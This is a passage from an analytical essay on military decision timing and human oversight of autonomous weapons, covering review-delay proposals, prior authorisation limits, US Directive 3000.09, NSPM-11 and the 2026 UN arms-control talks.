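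Now suppose the force waits two minutes for a second sensor, which exposes 90 per cent of the decoys, but one launcher in five escapes during the wait. The force uses only 1.5 missiles for each launcher it destroys, so its 100 missiles destroy about 67 launchers. Firing at once would be better if the launchers were about to fire, or if missiles were so cheap that wasting them did not matter.

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make a broader argument of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which determines what matters and how much. AI makes prediction easier, and they argue that this makes judgement more valuable, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. For example, software might estimate that a building holds 20 fighters, but someone still has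 to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to the family next door.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data is plentiful and goals are clear, as in ordering spare parts, and people to keep the advantage where data is scarce and goals are disputed, as in strategy. They also expect an enemy to respond to good software by changing the problem it has to solve. If software learns to recognise rocket launchers, the enemy may hide them in ordinary lorries or park them beside a hospital. Goldfarb and Lindsay think wars could become longer and less decisive as a result.

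Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument seriously challenges the idea that AI must make wars faster, but it relies on economic reasoning and historical examples and does not measure tempo. AI has also improved greatly since 2020, so machines can probably do well with less data than Goldfarb and Lindsay assumed. Their point about the enemy is stronger, because opponents have reason to look for weaknesses even in excellent software.

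People may also lack the time to use their judgement, however valuable it is. Goldfarb and Lindsay recognise that people can sometimes exercise judgement in advance and let a machine apply it many times. A captain does this by switching on automatic fire within set limits. The method works badly in situations that nobody foresaw, which a clever enemy tries to create.

Faster information may create new delays. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while deciding still needs a person's judgement. They warn that senior leaders who can watch a battle live may start to direct it themselves. If many units then wait for the same general, decisions will pile up as they did for the officer in the queueing examples.

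### Where people are losing control of timing

Competition rewards speed in some parts of war much more than in others.

| Level | What usually sets the pace | How often seconds decide the outcome | Evidence that people are losing control of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | The incoming weapon's speed and how far away sensors detect it | Often | Strong for fast weapons and large salvos |
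| Tactical engagement | Who detects and fires first, and how long weapons take to arrive | Sometimes | Mixed |
| Operational planning | Supplies, movement, weather and damage assessment | Rarely | Weak |
| Political decision | Leaders, allies and negotiations | Rarely, apart from nuclear warnings | Weak for most decisions |

Crews have faced such deadlines for decades, so the case for interception does not depend on a forecast. Rivalry shortens the time they have mainly by encouraging attackers to build faster and stealthier missiles and fire more of them. The pressure to automate has a limit, because a defender gains little by deciding faster than the incoming weapon requires. For example, a crew with eight minutes of warning does not need to respond in one second.

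Tactical engagements vary the most in how well they support the claim that competition forces the pace of war upward. The claim is convincing for tanks that meet at close range and for jammers and radios that change frequency many times a second, but less so for an artillery battery firing at a supply depot. If large swarms begin to fight each other, many more engagements could resemble the tank duel, but Scharre thinks swarms on that scale are probably decades away, if they come at all.

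Planners can be as rushed as missile crews, but the pressure usually comes from their own commanders, who want more strikes per day. Competition with the enemy only weakly justifies this pressure, because a force that strikes 300 well-checked targets may achieve more than one that strikes 1,000 and hits many decoys.

Political leaders usually have hours or days to decide, but machines can still limit their choices. In RAND's wargame, attacks on uncrewed vehicles led to the sinking of a submarine and the deaths of its crew. After a real incident like that, leaders might have all night to decide what to do, but they would be responding to deaths none of them had planned.

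## Ways to give people more time

Commanders and engineers can relax the deadlines that their own side sets. Against an incoming missile, a ship's crew can gain time only by detecting it earlier or by making part of the decision before the attack. Officers, lawmakers and researchers have proposed measures for both kinds of deadline. All have drawbacks, and some fail when crews have the least time.

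### A minimum review time

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. She draws partly on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of what was happening. Extra time helped up to about seven seconds and made little difference after that. She bases an upper limit on research into telling friend from foe in combat, where people did much worse when position reports arrived about ten seconds late.

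The upper limit is doubtful because research on late reports doesn't show that a ten-second review would do harm. An officer who watches a live track for ten seconds keeps getting new information, unlike a soldier whose map is ten seconds out of date.

The five-second minimum would apply to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when the threat is not urgent. Commanders could waive it, or lengthen it when many civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous. Viteznik exempts vehicle protection systems, guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells, and other defences against incoming weapons. She accepts that the delay would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that fire at machine speed.

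For most attacks the five-second delay would matter little. In that time a boat travelling at 50 knots covers about 130 m, and a lorry at 10 m/s covers 50 m. But when two tank crews meet at close range, either could be dead within five seconds, so their commanders would probably waive the rule.

But five seconds may allow only a glance. The officer judging radar tracks in the earlier example was right 80 per cent of the time after 5 seconds and 98 per cent after 22. One user of Israel's Lavender system reported spending 20 seconds on each target, four times Viteznik's minimum, and still feeling like "a stamp of approval".

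The exemptions cover the cases where time is shortest, and a machine can put a case in that group by mistake. In 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Viteznik writes that the operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put the time at about a minute, so a five-second minimum would have changed nothing. The minimum probably would not have applied anyway, because the software had labelled the jet an incoming missile. The captain of the USS Gettysburg also believed he was firing at missiles.

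The rule has another gap, which is easier to close. Viteznik starts the clock when the machine makes its recommendation. If ten recommendations arrive together, all ten targets become available for attack five seconds later, which gives the officer half a second for each. Starting the clock when she opens each recommendation would fix this. Software could also hold back the next recommendation until she is ready, as in task-release control.

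### Deciding before the attack

With prior authorisation, people use the time before an attack to set limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of shots.

In the earlier example of a ship using its own radar against a cruise missile flying at 300 m/s, the crew had time to fire one interceptor if it took a minute to decide, and two if it decided within 45 seconds. A system that fires as soon as it confirms the track has time for four attempts, with 5 seconds between them to check the result.

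Suppose each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting the missile, and one miss does not make another more likely. The missile gets through 30 per cent of the time against one interceptor, 9 per cent against two and 0.8 per cent against four. The captain has to weigh that gain against the risk that the system fires at something harmless.

Limits can reduce this risk. Suppose the captain permits automatic fire at objects flying toward the ship below 100 m and faster than 200 m/s. The permission covers a sector facing the hostile coast, out to 30 km, from 20:00 to midnight. After firing eight interceptors, the system must stop until someone renews the permission. The table shows how the system responds to different objects approaching in that sector.

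| Object | Height and speed | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 5 m, 300 m/s | Fires |
| Airliner at cruising height | 10,000 m, 250 m/s | Holds fire because it is too high |
| Airliner about to land | 90 m, 70 m/s | Holds fire because it is too slow |
| Attack drone | 50 m, 50 m/s | Holds fire because it is too slow, and leaves the decision to the crew |
| Ballistic missile | 20,000 m, 1,500 m/s | Holds fire because it is too high, unless the captain has given separate permission |
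| Friendly jet flying low | 60 m, 230 m/s | Fires, unless an identification signal stops it |

Suppose an airliner enters the zone at cruising height at 21:10, and a cruise missile appears below it a minute later. The system can fire at the missile without treating the airliner as a target. The remaining danger is that the interceptor's seeker picks up the airliner instead, as Hawley believes happened with the Navy F-18 in 2003. That is unlikely when the airliner is 10 km above the missile, but more likely if the airliner is coming in to land in the same direction as the missile.

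The captain could suspend automatic fire whenever an airliner is inside the zone, but this would weaken the ship's defence. An airliner at 250 m/s takes four minutes to fly across a circle with a radius of 30 km. If ten cross every hour, one at a time, the ship loses its automatic defence for 40 minutes of each hour, and an attacker can wait for the next airliner. Suspending fire only when an airliner is low and close to the interceptor's path would keep the automatic defence on for longer.

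These limits use measured height and speed, which are harder to get wrong than a label such as "hostile". When the USS Vincennes fired at Iran Air Flight 655, the ship's system had correctly recorded the airliner at 12,950 feet, or almost 4 km. An automatic mode limited to objects below 100 m would not have fired. But the limit would not have corrected what the crew believed, and the captain could still have fired by hand.

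A low-flying friendly jet is the hardest case because it moves much like a missile. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If a captain allowed automatic fire because of that belief, the ship could shoot down a jet that was still in the air. The permission would be safer if the carrier confirmed that every aircraft was on deck. Letting the permission expire after minutes instead of hours would also make it safer.

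*Meaningful Human Command* (2023), by the Australian researcher Kate Devitt, proposes advance control directives. They are modeled on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would set out in advance what an autonomous weapon may do and in what circumstances. Devitt intends the directives for fights too fast for anyone to follow and for operations so slow that nobody could stay attentive, such as an underwater vehicle's patrol lasting weeks.

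Writing a directive in advance gives lawyers and commanders time to argue over hard cases and records who agreed to what. But unlike a patient who signs a medical directive, a commander accepts risks for other people, such as airline passengers who know nothing about it. Directives also go out of date. If a ceasefire begins while an autonomous vehicle is out of contact, the vehicle will keep following permission that its commander would now withdraw.

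### Defaults and pauses

When nobody answers in time, the weapon can fire or hold fire. The better default depends on how often its alarms are right. With the earlier aid, which labels 90 per cent of tracks correctly, if only 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, firing by default is better only if a missed attack is more than 11 times as bad as a mistaken shot. If half the tracks are hostile, firing by default is better unless a mistaken shot is more than nine times as bad as a missed attack.

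The same ship can fire by default at objects too fast to be aircraft and hold fire by default on everything else. The crew then has to keep track of which default applies to which objects, something the Patriot command centre's director failed to do before the F-18 shootdown.

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires a weapon that can't keep to its commander's limits to end the engagement or get further instructions from its operator (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023, the current published version). A draft law goes further, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed rules that would require operators to be able to supervise and stop these weapons, with fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control.

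Returning to manual control helps most when people still have good information. If a ship loses its data link, its crew still has the ship's own radar but loses the shared picture, just as the machine does. Link 16 was down on the night the Gettysburg fired, and the people who decided to fire were wrong. A stronger rule would also change what counts as enough evidence. For example, if the link or the identification equipment has failed, the crew could be required to disregard a missing friendly signal.

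Nobody can take manual control of a drone that has lost its link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes most of today's uncrewed systems as depending on a continuous link, without which they fall from the sky or drift off course. Designers can make a drone return, circle until the link recovers or continue to a target that a person has already chosen. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a drone that holds fire or turns back, but jamming one that looks for new targets by itself in effect puts it in an autonomous mode.

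The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links, but it lists degraded communications among the failures that designers must guard against. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would also count as an autonomous weapon under the directive and would normally need a special review.

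A third safeguard is a pause after a set number of engagements, similar to the five-second halt that ended the 2010 futures crash. It can't prevent the first mistake, but it limits how often a system can repeat it. In the first week of the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired automatically at 20 false targets created by stray signals. If each battery had needed permission to fire again after its first engagement, someone might have noticed the pattern earlier.

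A limit on how many engagements a system can carry out before the crew must renew permission can stop the system during a real attack. If ten missiles arrive together and the limit is four, six are still coming when the system pauses. At 300 m/s, each travels 3 km in the 10 seconds the crew takes to renew permission. An enemy who knows the limit can also use it up with cheap drones before sending missiles. Counting only engagements that no second sensor has confirmed would reduce both problems, because an attack confirmed by a second sensor would not trigger the pause.

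### More people, and people who can object

The simplest way to shorten a queue is to add reviewers, like the second officer in the earlier example. But keeping one extra console staffed around the clock takes four or five people working 40-hour weeks, even if the rush lasts only ten minutes a month. Extra reviewers also can't help a captain who has 15 seconds to make one decision. And reviewers who all read the same outdated file, as may have happened before the Minab strike, are likely to repeat the same mistake.

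Commanders can also delegate authority to crews so that they don't have to wait for permission. If a request and its answer each take 20 seconds, asking headquarters uses 40 of the 60 seconds a ship has. The US Navy has long practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act within their commander's intentions and report what they are doing, and the commander steps in only to stop them. This saves time, but the commander's veto can come too late, as a Patriot operator's can when the system is in automatic mode.

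A lower-level crew may also know less than its commanders, so delegating the authority to fire is much safer when the crew gets the commanders' information too. If Canada's investigators are right about Flight 752, Iranian commanders probably gave missile units the authority to fire, perhaps without the flight data that would have identified the airliner.

Civil airlines have the most experience in teaching crews to challenge a captain. In December 1978 a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. His crew knew fuel was low but did not warn him forcefully enough. United later began training crews to speak up and captains to listen, and other airlines adopted similar programmes.

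On the Vincennes, one officer suggested about three minutes before the launch that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the crew still fired. A stronger arrangement would assign one officer only to look for evidence that a target is harmless, with a separate display and the power to delay a shot by ten seconds. A missile flying at 300 m/s would get 3 km closer during each delay. Against the Houthis' ballistic missiles, ten seconds could be all the time the captain has to decide. The officer would also be little help if everyone shared the same false belief, as on the Gettysburg.

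Training can help crews make better use of the few seconds they have. If every drill ends in an attack, crews learn that an alarm means an attack. Instructors can mix in airliners with faulty transponders, friendly jets returning late and alarms caused by broken equipment, and reward crews for holding fire when that is right. The Army has added such cases to Patriot training, but training can't prepare crews for a fault that nobody has discovered.

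Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that people supervising autonomous systems must do more than passively monitor them. They want mandatory human checkpoints when a fight is about to escalate, regular reviews, and logs that investigators can audit. They would also adjust a system's autonomy to the mission, allowing more when time is short and less when the risk is high. Their model doesn't settle what to do when time is short and the risk is high, as when an unidentified aircraft flies towards a warship. They report no test of the model, so its effect on crews is not yet known.

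### What US policy requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. It covers testing, training and displays as well as firing.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. It still counts as semi-autonomous if the operator selects a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the machine controls the "timing of when to fire".

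Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need. Defences against time-critical or saturation attacks are exempt from it if an operator supervises them, they protect people at a base or aboard a vehicle or ship, and they select only equipment as targets. The other requirements, including testing and human judgement, still apply.

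This exemption is broader than Viteznik's, which covers only defences against incoming weapons. Equipment presumably includes aircraft with people aboard, so a system for shooting down attacking jets could qualify. The operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the directive does not specify a time in seconds. Testing would therefore have to establish whether a real crew could stop a mistaken shot in time.

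The directive also does not address software that recommends targets without firing. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons to attack them. This change would bring a future version of Maven under the senior review if it could order strikes by itself, but it would not cover today's version, even when a hurried officer approves everything it recommends.

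On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No published report seems to confirm that the Pentagon had issued the new version by early December, so it is unclear whether the 2023 rules still apply unchanged.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned in a June letter whether 90 days allowed enough time for analysis. He asked how the update would prevent friendly fire and warned that enemies might trick hastily fielded systems into causing incidents. Allies could then stop American forces from using their bases or airspace.

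Outsiders can't easily judge how well the current policy works. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. It may also lack the staff to enforce stricter rules. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

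The Senate committee's draft would put the review process into law and require records of how each system selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The database could be the most useful part, because investigators now learn mainly from crews who shot down the wrong aircraft and rarely hear about those who stopped in time. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress.

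American allies use similar language. Britain's standard is "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's is "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Neither phrase specifies how long a person should have to decide.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed the principle that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Working drafts in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

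The 2023 wording closely resembles prior authorisation. It concerns limits that people set beforehand and guarantees them no minimum time once an attack begins. A later treaty that took the same approach would do more to make commanders plan carefully than to help a captain who has 10 seconds to decide.

On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference ended in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and only afterwards will states decide whether it should be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia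 argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the outcome a setback, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward". The group could finish a text in 2028 at the earliest, and any one state could still block it.

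### Giving machines the decision

Hill and Gerras, who expect armed forces to let machines decide in high-intensity war, warn that overloaded officers may hide their failures. A commander who sees that officers have approved every target on time may then conclude that they can handle more.

Directive 3000.09 supports them on one point. A weapon needs no senior review if its operator selects every target, even if in practice the operator accepts whatever the machine suggests. If the same weapon didn't need the operator's approval, it would normally have to go through two rounds of review. Admitting that the machine decides could therefore lead to more testing than pretending that a person does.

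Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI system designed to weigh risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using AI designed only for decision support. But designers could make a decision support system weigh those risks too. The comparison therefore mixes two questions, how well the software weighs human life and who makes the final choice, and they offer no test that separates the two.

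Summers accepts much of their diagnosis. He writes that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of human oversight while AI selects targets at machine speed, but he wants them to redesign oversight, not abandon it. He thinks allied governments should agree now on which judgements people must keep. He regards automated air defences as the closest precedent, because they complete engagements by themselves but only within narrow limits set by people.

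Critics of handing the decision to a machine often argue that a machine cannot be held accountable in court. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for each weapon, but that person need not approve each shot. A captain who switches on automatic fire for four hours, within limits she understands, can be held responsible for the result. Holding her responsible would be much harder if the weapon could choose among targets that neither she nor its designers had foreseen.

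The need to correct errors is a stronger reason to keep people involved. Every copy of a program has the same faults. Suppose a fault makes an automatic defence always mistake one type of friendly jet for a missile. If 20 of these jets fly past in an hour and engineers need an hour to find the fault, the system may fire at all 20. If the system must stop for a person's review after two engagements, it can fire at no more than two before the review.

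Some checks on an autonomous system could be automated. A second program, built separately and using different sensors, might catch a fault in milliseconds. But software that compares two radar tracks can't detect that a ceasefire has begun unless someone enters that information, or judge whether a commander's limits still suit the mission. People can make these checks between engagements, when they may have minutes or hours, and they need the authority to switch the system off.

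On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the carrier group's lawyer was the one who noticed a friendly marking on a supposed missile. A fully automatic defence would still need someone watching as the lawyer did, and a faster way to stop it than calling over the radio.
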